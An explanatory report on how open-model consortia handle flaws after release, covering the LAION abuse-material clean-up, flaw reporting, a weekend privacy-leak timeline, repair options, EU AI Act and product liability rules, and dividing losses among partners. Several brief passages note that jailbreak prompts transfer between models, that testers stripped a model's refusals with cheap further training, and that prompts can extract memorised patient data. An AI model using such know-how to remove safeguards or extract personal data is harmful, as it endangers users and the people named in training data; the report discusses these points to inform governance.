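LAION calls its figure of 2,236 links an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. Stanford's report called its own count a "significant undercount", partly because the lists of known material are incomplete. LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images on those lists, and nobody knows how many others there were. LAION also could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded, and it urged them to delete the old dataset or clean it themselves. Thiel told 404 Media that it was too late for cleaning and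 that websites should stop hosting the datasets.

LAION took "full accountability" for the accuracy of what it publishes but described itself as a non-profit with limited resources. Its account of the clean-up credits child protection groups, Human Rights Watch and Stanford but does not mention help from Stability AI. When 404 Media asked about the findings, Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway later removed that model from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stability AI may have helped LAION privately, but as far as the public record shows, the companies dealt with their own models while LAION, a small association, and several charities repaired the dataset. A consortium with a rich backer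 should get a written commitment from the backer to provide staff and money for incidents before one occurs.

### Flaws that affect several developers

Several companies had used LAION's data, so telling only LAION would not have been enough. Flaws in models spread in similar ways. If start-up C sold the dataset containing the patient records to other developers, their models might repeat the same diagnosis. A prompt that defeats one model's safety training often works on competing models too.

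In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a system for reporting problems with AI models, based on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard report form, developers would promise not to sue those who act in good faith, and a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how organisations could subscribe to reports from such a centre. Meta might subscribe to those tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

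A year later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave any guidance on child abuse material. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The team found little evidence that developers shared reports with their competitors. They built a form with six compulsory fields that can send one report to dozens of developers, databases and security agencies.

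This should save reporters a lot of work, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also doesn't prepare notifications for regulators such as the AI Office, so the provider still has to meet its own deadlines. The team has left flaws that spread through shared training data, which matter most in C's case, for future work. A coordination centre can deliver a report only to the contact that a consortium gives it. If that contact is a mailing list like BLOOM's, the report will arrive sooner but still wait for a reply, because no named person has to give one.

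### A flaw reported on a Friday

Suppose A, B and C adopted the improved responsibility table but never fully carried it out. B has the duty to withdraw the model, but A still holds the publishing account. A was supposed to keep copies of C's records, but nobody asked for them before C left the project in the spring.

| Time | Hours since the report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | 0 | A researcher emails the address on the model card with a prompt that produces a patient's name and diagnosis. Only A's project manager reads that mailbox, and the manager has gone home. |
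| Saturday, 10:00 | 18 | An engineer at B sees the researcher's post on the model's discussion page, runs the prompt and gets the same diagnosis. |
| Saturday, 11:00 | 19 | B's logs show that the text came from C's data. The engineer emails A, asks it to hide the model and considers the matter passed on. |
| Monday, 09:00 | 65 | A's project manager reads both emails and tries to reach C, whose old phone number no longer works. |
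| Monday, 15:00 | 71 | A finds a colleague with the login, who hides the model. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | 90 | The 72 hours that began with B's test run out. A is still trying to learn from C whether the patient is real. |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | 115 | A notifies the data protection authority. |

The notification is 25 hours late if the deadline runs from B's test. A could argue that it became aware only on Monday morning and so had until Thursday. The authority may not accept that from a university that published an address and left it unread all weekend. B cannot make this argument, because it knew on Saturday and notified nobody.

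The deadline passes on Tuesday, but the mistake happened on Saturday at 11:00, when B assumed that A would notify the authority because A was the provider. B already had enough information to do it, since a first notification can be incomplete. A then waited for C to explain where the record came from, although the law did not require A to know this before reporting the leak. C is still responsible for data it handled as a partner, even though it has left the consortium, but this is little help when the others can't reach anyone there.

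During the 71-hour delay, people would also have downloaded the model about 1,170 times, at BLOOM's rate of nearly 12,000 downloads a month.

The partners could have avoided most of this with a second login and a weekend rota. The Friday email would also have reached B's engineer on duty, who could have reproduced the leak by 17:00 and hidden the model ten minutes later, after about 20 downloads. A's data protection officer could have sent a short notification on Saturday and used A's copy of C's records on Monday to find the hospital the letter came from. The hospital could then have told the patient, whom the partners could not contact themselves. A consortium can test this arrangement before a release by sending itself a fake report late on a Friday and timing how long someone takes to hide a test model.

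## Fixing a model after release

Hiding a model stops new downloads, but the patient's diagnosis is still in the weights of every copy that users already have. Someone has to repair the model and persuade people to install the new version, perhaps years after the partners have spent the grant. The EU AI Act requires the provider to keep certain documents up to date, but it sets no general duty to repair a model of this size.

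### What each fix achieves

The partners in the invented consortium have several options once they know that their model repeats a diagnosis from start-up C's data.

| Fix | What it achieves | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without the record | New weights that never learned the diagnosis | A full training run | Cost |
| Further training of the existing model | A model less likely to repeat the diagnosis | A little computing time | The diagnosis may remain in the weights |
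| Output filter | Blocks the diagnosis before the user sees it | A program and a list of what to block | Works only where users run it |
| Changed model card | Warns people who visit the page | The login | Copies elsewhere keep the old card |
| Withdrawn download | Ends the official supply | The login | Copies elsewhere stay online |

Training a model from scratch costs far more than training it further. Suppose the model is the size of Prelude, and a modern processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour. Training from scratch would then take about 380,000 processor-hours and cost €760,000. Further training on 100 billion tokens would cost about €7,600. The hourly price is an assumption, and staff would cost extra, but training from scratch needs 100 times as much computing whatever the price.

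Most consortia will therefore choose further training, which teaches the model to avoid an answer but does not reliably remove the underlying information. Anyone with the weights can try to reverse that training, much as the Apertus testers removed their own model's refusals.

An output filter is easy to add, but it is a separate program, so anyone who runs the weights without it still gets the diagnosis. A plain list of names to block would also reveal who had complained. Developers can instead publish a hash of each name and have the filter block any text whose hash is on the list. This would normally catch only exact matches, so a misspelt name would get through. Anyone who suspects that a particular person is on the list could also check by hashing that person's name.

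None of these fixes changes a copy that someone has already downloaded. The hosting company FriendliAI still offered the first Apertus after version 1.5 came out, with the privacy notice that the Swiss AI Initiative (2025) had written for the older model. Derivatives also have to be updated separately. Within weeks of the original's release, an outsider published *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion that runs on standard software. If the Swiss team corrects its weights, somebody has to convert them again. The team also has 16 compact models of its own to check, and EPFL researchers have built a family of medical models, MeditronFO, partly on Apertus.

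Hosted services are easier to fix because the operator can replace the weights for all its users at once. CSCS launched such a service for its users with Apertus 1.5. A free public service also exists, but LM Studio's *apertus 2509* warns that it runs on donated computing time and may not always be available.

### What the AI Act requires after release

The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release. The provider's duties therefore still apply to a corrected version, even if the provider calls it a new model. The provider must apply its copyright policy throughout the lifecycle, and keep the technical documentation up to date unless the open-source exemption applies.

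The provider also needs to update the public summary of training data if it trains the model on more data. The European Commission expects updates every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary. The provider must publish the updated summary at the same time as the modified model. If University A is the provider and company B does the further training for it, A needs B's data records before it can release the fix.

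These rules require more paperwork from a provider that keeps improving its model than from one that abandons it, because without further training there is no new data to add to the summary. But the abandoned model still has a provider, and the Commission keeps its enforcement powers over it. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office prefers to discuss technical compliance with providers first and reserves its formal powers for cases where that fails. The Commission would therefore probably question a university with outdated records before fining it.

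It is unclear when these duties end. The Commission describes a model's lifecycle as covering its development, market availability and use. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can end all three by switching it off. People may keep using open weights for decades, so on a literal reading the lifecycle could outlast the consortium, and perhaps the provider too.

### How Apertus handles deletion requests

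Of the three main cases, Apertus has the clearest public procedure for people who want their personal data removed. They can write to the dataset's owner or directly to the Apertus team. Since the first release, the team has changed what it promises to do in response.

The original plan relied on an output filter. Under its use policy of 1 September 2025, the Swiss National AI Institute would regularly issue a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received. Users could download the file and apply it to the model's output. The institute strongly advised them to do so every six months but did not require it. The policy made each user an independent controller of any personal data they processed with the model, so a company that ignored the file would have to answer for its own use of the data.

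The file does not seem to have been published. In late July 2026, almost eleven months after the release, *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, still said that no filter was available and that users should check back regularly. There may have been no requests that needed one.

The team changed the procedure with version 1.5. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team now tries to meet deletion requests by updating its training-data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to install the new weights every six months but, as before, does not require them to. BLOOM's licence does require users to make reasonable efforts to update.

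New weights are a better remedy than a filter, which users can forget to switch on. But the team makes the new weights by training the old ones further. If a patient's record was in the original 15 trillion tokens, leaving it out of the next 2 trillion doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The team fully meets a request to delete the record only when it trains a model from scratch on data that excludes it.

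The team reduces this risk during training by excluding about one token in 50 from what the model learns to predict. The Swiss National AI Institute says this prevents the model from memorising passages longer than 50 tokens word for word. This should work well to stop the model from copying a newspaper article. But a name and a diagnosis take up far fewer than 50 tokens, so patients' privacy depends more on the filter that removes personal information before training.

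The six-month cycle may also be too slow. Where the GDPR applies, a controller normally has one month to tell people what it has done about their request, or three in complicated cases. Someone who makes a request just after a release could wait almost six months for the next weights. Until then, the team could use the filter file it originally planned.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. The institute's summary lists 14 July as the date it went on the EU market, while Public AI, which offers Apertus internationally, dates the release to 24 July in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The earlier date may refer to the first upload, and is safer to use for legal deadlines.

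The team trained the 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B model on another 2 trillion. Both can now take images and audio as input, follow instructions better and work through a problem before answering. They accept up to 262,144 tokens of text at a time, four times as many as before.

The new version, like most, mixes repairs with new features, which makes it harder for a careful user to accept. At launch, users had to install modified versions of two standard programs to run it. It also wrote toxic text more often than its predecessor in one of the team's own tests. A hospital that had tested version 1.0 for months might reasonably keep it, but would then miss any privacy fixes. The team could also release an update to the old version that only corrects known faults.

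Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, version 1.5 is probably the same model as 1.0. But AIAL lists it as a new model, and the institute wrote "N/A" in the summary's field for other models it depends on. The summary covers all 17 trillion text tokens of the 70B model, so readers can still see what went into both stages. But a line linking the versions would help people whose data was in 1.0 understand that 1.5 may have inherited it.

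### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone outside the consortium may repair or adapt the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not specify whether the original provider, the modifier or both are then responsible. To address this, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

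| Model | Original training compute | One third |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

An outsider would have to train Prelude on more than about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Very few would, and the Commission expects few modifiers to reach it at present. If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary model falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Prelude's makers have published the number of parameters and tokens, so its modifiers can estimate the original compute and use the higher threshold.

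A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for what it changed. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the modifier's summary covers only the data used for the modification and should name the original model. The modifier doesn't have to account for C's patient records, which it may never have seen.

The test is simple to apply, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes hardly any compute and can make the model much more dangerous. Measured in tokens, the update to the smaller Apertus model was 27 per cent of the size of its original training, and the update to the larger one was 13 per cent. If an outside company had done the same work, it would have added two new kinds of input and stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still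 treat the company as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg therefore propose combining the compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would catch small but dangerous changes, though a hobbyist would find it harder to apply than a single number. They also recommend keeping the base version, so that testers can run the same prompt on both models and see which one has the fault. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because if only the modified model reveals the diagnosis, the original may still have learned it, and the extra training may have made it easier to extract.

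### When one partner retrains the model alone

If A was the provider and B wants to retrain the model for its own customers after the project ends, B may count as a downstream modifier, even though it trained the original and has all the checkpoints. The Commission defines a downstream modifier as someone distinct from the original provider who isn't acting on its behalf.

| What B does | Probable result under the AI Act |
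|---|---|
| Fixes the model at A's request | A remains the provider and updates its documents |
| Releases its own version, using less than a third of the original compute | B is probably not the provider of a new model, and A remains responsible for the original |
| Releases its own version, using more than a third | B becomes a provider, but only for its changes |
| Uploads a new version to the consortium's account without asking A | Unclear, and A may have to prove that B acted alone |

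Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that the one-third test never applies to the original provider, so it matters a great deal whether B was part of that provider. If the Commission had treated the consortium as the provider, B's later work might count as the consortium's own, and A and C could face questions about training they knew nothing about. If A alone was the provider, B could make substantial changes without becoming a provider, even though it knows the model better than anyone. B would still have any duties that come with its product, such as a medical device that uses the model.

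The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. This works when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but not when the weights are open, because everyone controls their own copy. The name on the release, the account B used and any instructions from A would probably be better evidence.

The partners can avoid most of this uncertainty with an exit clause in the consortium agreement. If B retrains the model for itself, it should use a new name and its own account, and state which version it started from. An official fix should go through the same release procedure as the original model.

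### When the grant ends

The end of funding is probably a bigger obstacle to repairs than any of these legal questions. Researchers on temporary contracts move to other jobs, and the supercomputing centre closes their accounts. The partners may still have the weights but no one who remembers how to run the training code. Unless they agreed otherwise, none of them is obliged to the others to fix the model.

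OpenEuroLLM has secured computing time only until the project ends, around the time its final models are due in January 2028, which leaves little time for maintenance. If a user finds a fault that February, the partners will have to pay for the repair from other funds.

Some consortia keep going by winning one grant after another. The makers of EuroLLM, another European family of models, have 2 million processor-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer for their next stage, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. At €2 an hour, that would be worth €4 million. But the time is for adding speech, images and video. Funders like to pay for new abilities, and users of older versions benefit only if they switch to the new one.

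Support for Apertus looks more secure because two permanent universities and a national computing centre back it. EPFL names Imanol Schlag, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut as the project's leaders and promises regular updates over the coming years. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years". But the team has not announced a maintenance budget or when support for each version will end, so a company building on Apertus can't tell how long its version will receive fixes.

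Published maintenance costs for models like these are hard to find. The figures below are based on the assumptions that an engineer costs €100,000 a year and that the partners support the model for five years.

| Arrangement | Cost over five years | What it provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named maintainer, one day a week | €100,000 | Someone who reads reports and can make small repairs | The person leaves or gets other work |
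| Reserve fund | €200,000, paid before release | Money for the maintainer, storage and some training | One large repair empties it |
| Successor foundation with one full-time engineer | More than €500,000 | A legal person that can hold the login, sign contracts and raise money | Donors lose interest |
| Published end-of-support date | Almost nothing | Time for users to plan a replacement | Users overlook it, and faults remain |

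A maintainer is the most important of these, because even with funding, someone has to answer emails. Listing a maintainer on a web page is a weak commitment unless that person's employer has agreed to give them time for the work.

The €200,000 reserve from the improved responsibility table would pay for the maintainer and leave €100,000. If storage and tests cost €10,000 a year, the partners would have €50,000 for repairs. That would buy enough computing time for six rounds of further training on 100 billion tokens, but would cover only about 7 per cent of the cost of retraining the model from scratch. The partners should decide before release what they will do if only full retraining would solve a problem. Most small consortia should plan to withdraw the model in that case.

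A foundation makes sense for a series of models with many users, especially if several companies will pay for its upkeep. It is too expensive for a single research model. Moving the login to a foundation wouldn't necessarily make the foundation the provider of versions A had already released, so A should keep its own records.

Every consortium can publish an end-of-support date, and should put it on the model card at release, because copies on other sites often keep the original card and may not include a date added later. The date doesn't cancel A's legal duties, and a missed update can still matter if someone is harmed and sues. When the date arrives, A should withdraw the public download and offer the weights to researchers on request. It should also keep the contact address working, because the patient may not discover the leak until years later.

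## Who pays when the model causes harm

People harmed by a model need to show that they suffered a loss the law recognises, that the model was defective or somebody was careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the loss. They also need a defendant who can pay. Where there are several defendants, they usually divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

The main new law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful, and it expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online.

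### The damage

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and for the loss of private data. Discrimination, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. The patient whose diagnosis the model revealed would therefore normally claim under the GDPR, unless the leak also caused something like medically certified depression.

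For product liability, suppose instead that start-up C's cleaning script deletes the commas that many European languages use as decimal points, so "2,5 mg" becomes "25 mg". Company B trains the model on the result, and University A doesn't catch the mistake in testing. The three partners then sell a medicines assistant based on the model under a joint name. Several users take ten times the correct dose, and their losses come to €12 million.

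The users can claim for treatment and lost income. Health insurers that paid for the treatment can usually claim that money back. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, but no country may cap a manufacturer's total liability.

### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th covered by neither this directive nor the 1985 one, which covers only products released before that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

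Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

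Victims normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has transposed it into national law. If their country misses the deadline, they may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime. A public university could be in a weaker position than a company, because EU law sometimes lets people enforce a directive directly against state bodies.

Prelude's base model came out less than a week before the change. OpenEuroLLM has promised an instruction-tuned version "in the next few weeks", so the new rules would apply to it.

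| | Base model, early December 2026 | Instruction-tuned version, if released after 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 1985 | 2024 |
| Is software a product? | Disputed | Yes |
| Property damage | Only above €500 | No minimum |
| Lost private data | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Proof | Victim has to prove the defect and the causal link | Court can presume either or both |
| Missing safety updates | Maker can usually argue that the defect arose after release | Maker can be liable while it controls updates |

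OpenEuroLLM could not avoid the new rules by calling the second version an update. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after the cut-off may bring an older product under those rules. Turning a model that only continues text into one that answers questions is probably a substantial modification, and a model released as a separate download would be a new product anyway.

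### Free models

The directive may not apply to Prelude at all, whatever the dates. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial, and supply by a non-profit normally isn't commercial either. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

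Whether the EU AI Act applies also depends on commercial activity, but the directive's recitals are more favorable to universities. A university might have to publish a training-data summary for a free model under the Act but owe an injured user nothing under the directive.

Prelude has a fairly good case for the exclusion because its licence is free and open, though the consortium's commercial plans weaken that case. The recitals also treat products made for a publicly funded service as having a business character, which a claimant could cite against a grant-funded project. A future version of Apertus could come under the directive if users still have to give contact details and those details are used for a newsletter.

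A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including faults that came with the model. The makers of the free model are not liable to the victim under the directive, because they never placed anything on the market. A chatbot built on Prelude's base model and first sold in January would therefore fall under the new rules, even though the base model came out in December. For most physical harm involving free European models, the company selling the product is the most likely to pay.

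### The defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect. A medicines assistant that multiplies doses by ten is clearly defective. A general-purpose model that makes the same mistake is a harder case, especially if its model card warns against medical use. Courts must consider the warning and any foreseeable misuse, but a warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe.

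It is slightly uncertain whether model weights count as software. The directive names AI systems as an example of software but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Hacker and Holweg read the directive as covering models as well as systems, which seems right for weights that users can run with standard programs. A dataset looks much more like information, so C may have a defence that A and B lack.

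Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the release. They lose this defence if the defect is the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within their control. Manufacturers have control as long as they can supply updates, either themselves or through someone else. The directive doesn't require them to write updates, but they may have to pay for the harm that follows if they don't.

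The assistant recommended wrong doses from the start, so the victims would not need this rule. The rule would help them if, two years after release, attackers found a new way to make the assistant recommend dangerous doses and nobody fixed the flaw. If the partners had published a corrected version, they would not be liable for harm that occurred because a user didn't install it.

An awkward side effect of the rule is that a consortium that dissolves and loses its login can argue that it no longer controls the model, while one that keeps a maintainer and a working login can still supply updates. Partners should still keep the login, because abandoning the model would not remove their liability for defects it had at release. They also don't need to worry that publishing a fix amounts to an admission, since a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

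### The causal link

The victims have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, including documents that the defendants have to compile for the case. The court presumes that the product was defective if a defendant refuses to disclose the evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

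If the evidence is still too technical, victims only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example, and a victim doesn't have to explain how the model works. Defendants can then try to prove the opposite, which is difficult if C has closed and nobody kept its records. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for this rule, which may conflict with the directive because its rules are supposed to be the same in every member state.

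Suppose another company had retrained the model before selling the assistant. Hacker and Holweg would use their comparison with the original to decide who pays. If the original doesn't produce the wrong doses in a statistically significant number of cases, only the company that retrained it pays. If both the original and the retraining contributed, both makers may be liable for the whole loss. The directive also excuses a company that modified a product if it proves the defect is in a part it didn't change. That defence works for a car with new brakes, but further training can alter any of a model's weights, so there may be no unchanged part.

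Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. That right normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A claim can therefore come long after the staff of a three-year project have left.

### Which partners the victims can sue

The directive defines a manufacturer more broadly than the AI Act defines a provider. Anyone who develops a product, has it developed, or puts their name on it counts as a manufacturer. A and B are probably both manufacturers of the assistant. If the consortium exists only as a contract, it is not a manufacturer, because a manufacturer has to be a natural or legal person.

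A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. B can't use this defence because it sells the assistant together with A. It could have used it if it had only trained the model and A had sold the assistant alone.

C also sells the assistant, so the victims can treat C as a manufacturer of the whole product. If C had only supplied the data, they would have to argue that the data was a defective component. C could then reply that the data was only information, or that the defect came from instructions A and B gave.

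Manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victims can collect all €12 million from A and leave A to recover what it can from B and C. No clause in the consortium agreement can limit what the victims receive.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative can also be liable. This would matter to the Swiss universities behind Apertus if they ever supplied a version commercially. Their authorised representative might be liable for defects, and would probably charge more to cover that risk.

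A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible party in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. This rule usually doesn't apply to a repository that only hosts files, but it might apply to one that presents a model as its own product. A model card that lists only a project name would not help that repository identify a responsible party or supplier.

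### Claims against a funder, host or tester

A funder, computing host or outside tester is normally not a manufacturer, so a victim suing one has to rely on negligence or a similar rule in national law. The victim must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it and caused the loss. Hacker and Holweg argue that each party should do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system.

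By that standard, a funder that only provides money and a computing centre that only keeps the machine running are both fairly safe from liability. The funder would be at more risk if its staff saw a failed safety test and insisted on the release anyway.

A repository may become liable for harm once someone tells it about a problem with a model. In a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google did not have to check every suggested search term in advance, but had to act once it knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights. A court could apply similar reasoning to a repository that ignored a clear report that a model was recommending lethal doses.

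Testers may face the largest risk of the three. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP went bankrupt, so women with the implants sued the certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants, but had to act on evidence that they might not meet the rules. The court left liability to national law. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

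A consortium's outside tester has less formal authority than a certifier, and a court may decide that the tester owes nothing to people it has never dealt with. The tester should still state in its report what it tested and what it left out. If it checked only for cyberattacks, it could then show that it never vouched for the model's medical advice.

Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act when they decide what care was reasonable. They also argue that breaking the act can itself justify damages in countries such as Germany, where people can sue over breaches of laws that protect individuals. This argument is stronger for a safety duty than for a duty to keep documents. It mainly helps people suing the provider, because the act gives an ordinary funder or outside tester few duties to break.

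In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. The withdrawal hurts people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as someone a model has defamed, because they generally still have to prove fault under national law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development as well. This now matters in practice because some of the harm in recent accidents with AI agents happened before the product was on sale, as Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

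### Stable Diffusion

The 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion shows how confusing joint releases can become. Its method came from CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, and a researcher at the company Runway. Stability AI supplied the computing power for training. CompVis published the first public versions, up to 1.4, on its Hugging Face page.

On 20 October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on its page. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face didn't know what the companies had agreed, so it marked the page as disputed. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU had developed the model, and thanked Stability AI for donating computing time. Stability AI soon withdrew its request.

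Fourteen months later, when Stanford's report on LAION-5B came out, Stability AI said Runway had released version 1.5. Stability AI had earlier claimed the model, when it looked valuable, but distanced itself once the model became an embarrassment. A signed agreement on who could publish each version would have made both positions harder to take.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but not Runway or the university. By the trial, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an illegal copy, which Stability AI had brought into the country.

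In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice rejected the claim that the model's weights were an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. She found some trade mark infringement because the model had generated images with Getty's watermarks. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these infringements as limited and historic. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

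Stability AI denied responsibility for the first versions because others had published them. Getty's claims over those versions appear to have succeeded only for images made through Stability AI's own online services, not for images made with weights downloaded from the Munich group's or Runway's pages. On that reading, Stability AI was responsible for what its own service produced because it sold access to the model, but donating the computing power did not make it responsible for the others' releases of the same model.

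The case concerned English trade mark law, so it does not establish who would pay for an injury. But it suggests that partners should record who publishes each version and who runs each service.

### Dividing a €12 million loss

The victims of the medicines assistant sue A, which pays all €12 million. A then brings a contribution claim against B and C for their shares. The directive leaves such claims to national law.

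If the partners agreed to split such losses 50/30/20, A should recover €3.6 million from B and €2.4 million from C. But C is insolvent and pays nothing. If the law divides C's share between A and B in proportion to their own shares, A bears five-eighths of the €2.4 million, or €1.5 million, and B bears €900,000. In total, A pays €7.5 million and B pays €4.5 million.

The German, French, Dutch, Italian, Spanish and Polish civil codes all spread an insolvent debtor's share among the other debtors. The Swiss Code of Obligations does too, but requires them to bear it equally, which on a literal reading would cost A slightly less and B slightly more. In England, a judge sets each contribution at what is just and equitable, so the result is harder to predict. Some American states have abolished joint and several liability for many claims. For those claims, each defendant pays only its own share,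 and the victims lose whatever C can't pay.

| Situation | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €6.0m | €3.6m | €2.4m | €0 |
| C insolvent, share spread in proportion | €7.5m | €4.5m | €0 | €0 |
| C insolvent, share spread equally | €7.2m | €4.8m | €0 | €0 |
| C insolvent, share not spread | €8.4m | €3.6m | €0 | €0 |
| C insolvent, no joint liability | €6.0m | €3.6m | €0 | €2.4m |
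| C insolvent, court divides by fault (10/30/60) | €3.0m | €9.0m | €0 | €0 |
| All can pay, but the consortium agreement caps B and C | €10.5m | €0.9m | €0.6m | €0 |

The table shows that A may have a bigger problem than C's insolvency. If the partners have not agreed on shares, a court will often divide the loss by how much each contributed to the harm. C might bear 60 per cent for deleting the commas, and B 30 per cent for failing to check the data. With C insolvent, B would owe three-quarters of the total.

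The liability cap could hurt A even more. Under HARMONY's cap, with a €3 million project, B would owe the other partners at most €900,000 and C €600,000. If the cap applies to contribution claims, A must bear €10.5 million even though both partners can pay. The consortium agreement should state whether the cap applies to these claims.

### What insurance and indemnities change

Insurance helps most with the partner that is likely to fail. If C had a €2 million policy and its insurer paid in full, A and B would have to cover only €400,000 of C's share. A would then pay €6.25 million in total and B €3.75 million. A and B might reasonably contribute to C's premium, since the policy would save them a combined €2 million.

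The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, and nobody yet knows how easily a model consortium will be able to buy it. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury, and to look for exclusions.

The partners should also check when the policy applies. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so one that ends with the grant would not cover a lawsuit filed two years later. Insurers sell "run-off" cover for claims made after a policy ends. Ideally it would last ten years from the final release, though a small consortium may be unable to find or afford cover for that long.

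An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss. If B promises to cover everything A has to pay, A loses no money as long as B can afford €12 million. The victims can still sue A first, and if B goes bankrupt, the promise is almost worthless. A should therefore ask B for proof of insurance along with the indemnity.

Indemnities can also protect the weakest partner. Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software company's product as a component can agree not to claim money back from that company. C might ask for such a clause before joining. That may be fair in return for its work, but A and B should then budget for C's €2.4 million themselves. The partners' €200,000 repair reserve would cover less than 2 per cent of the victims' losses.
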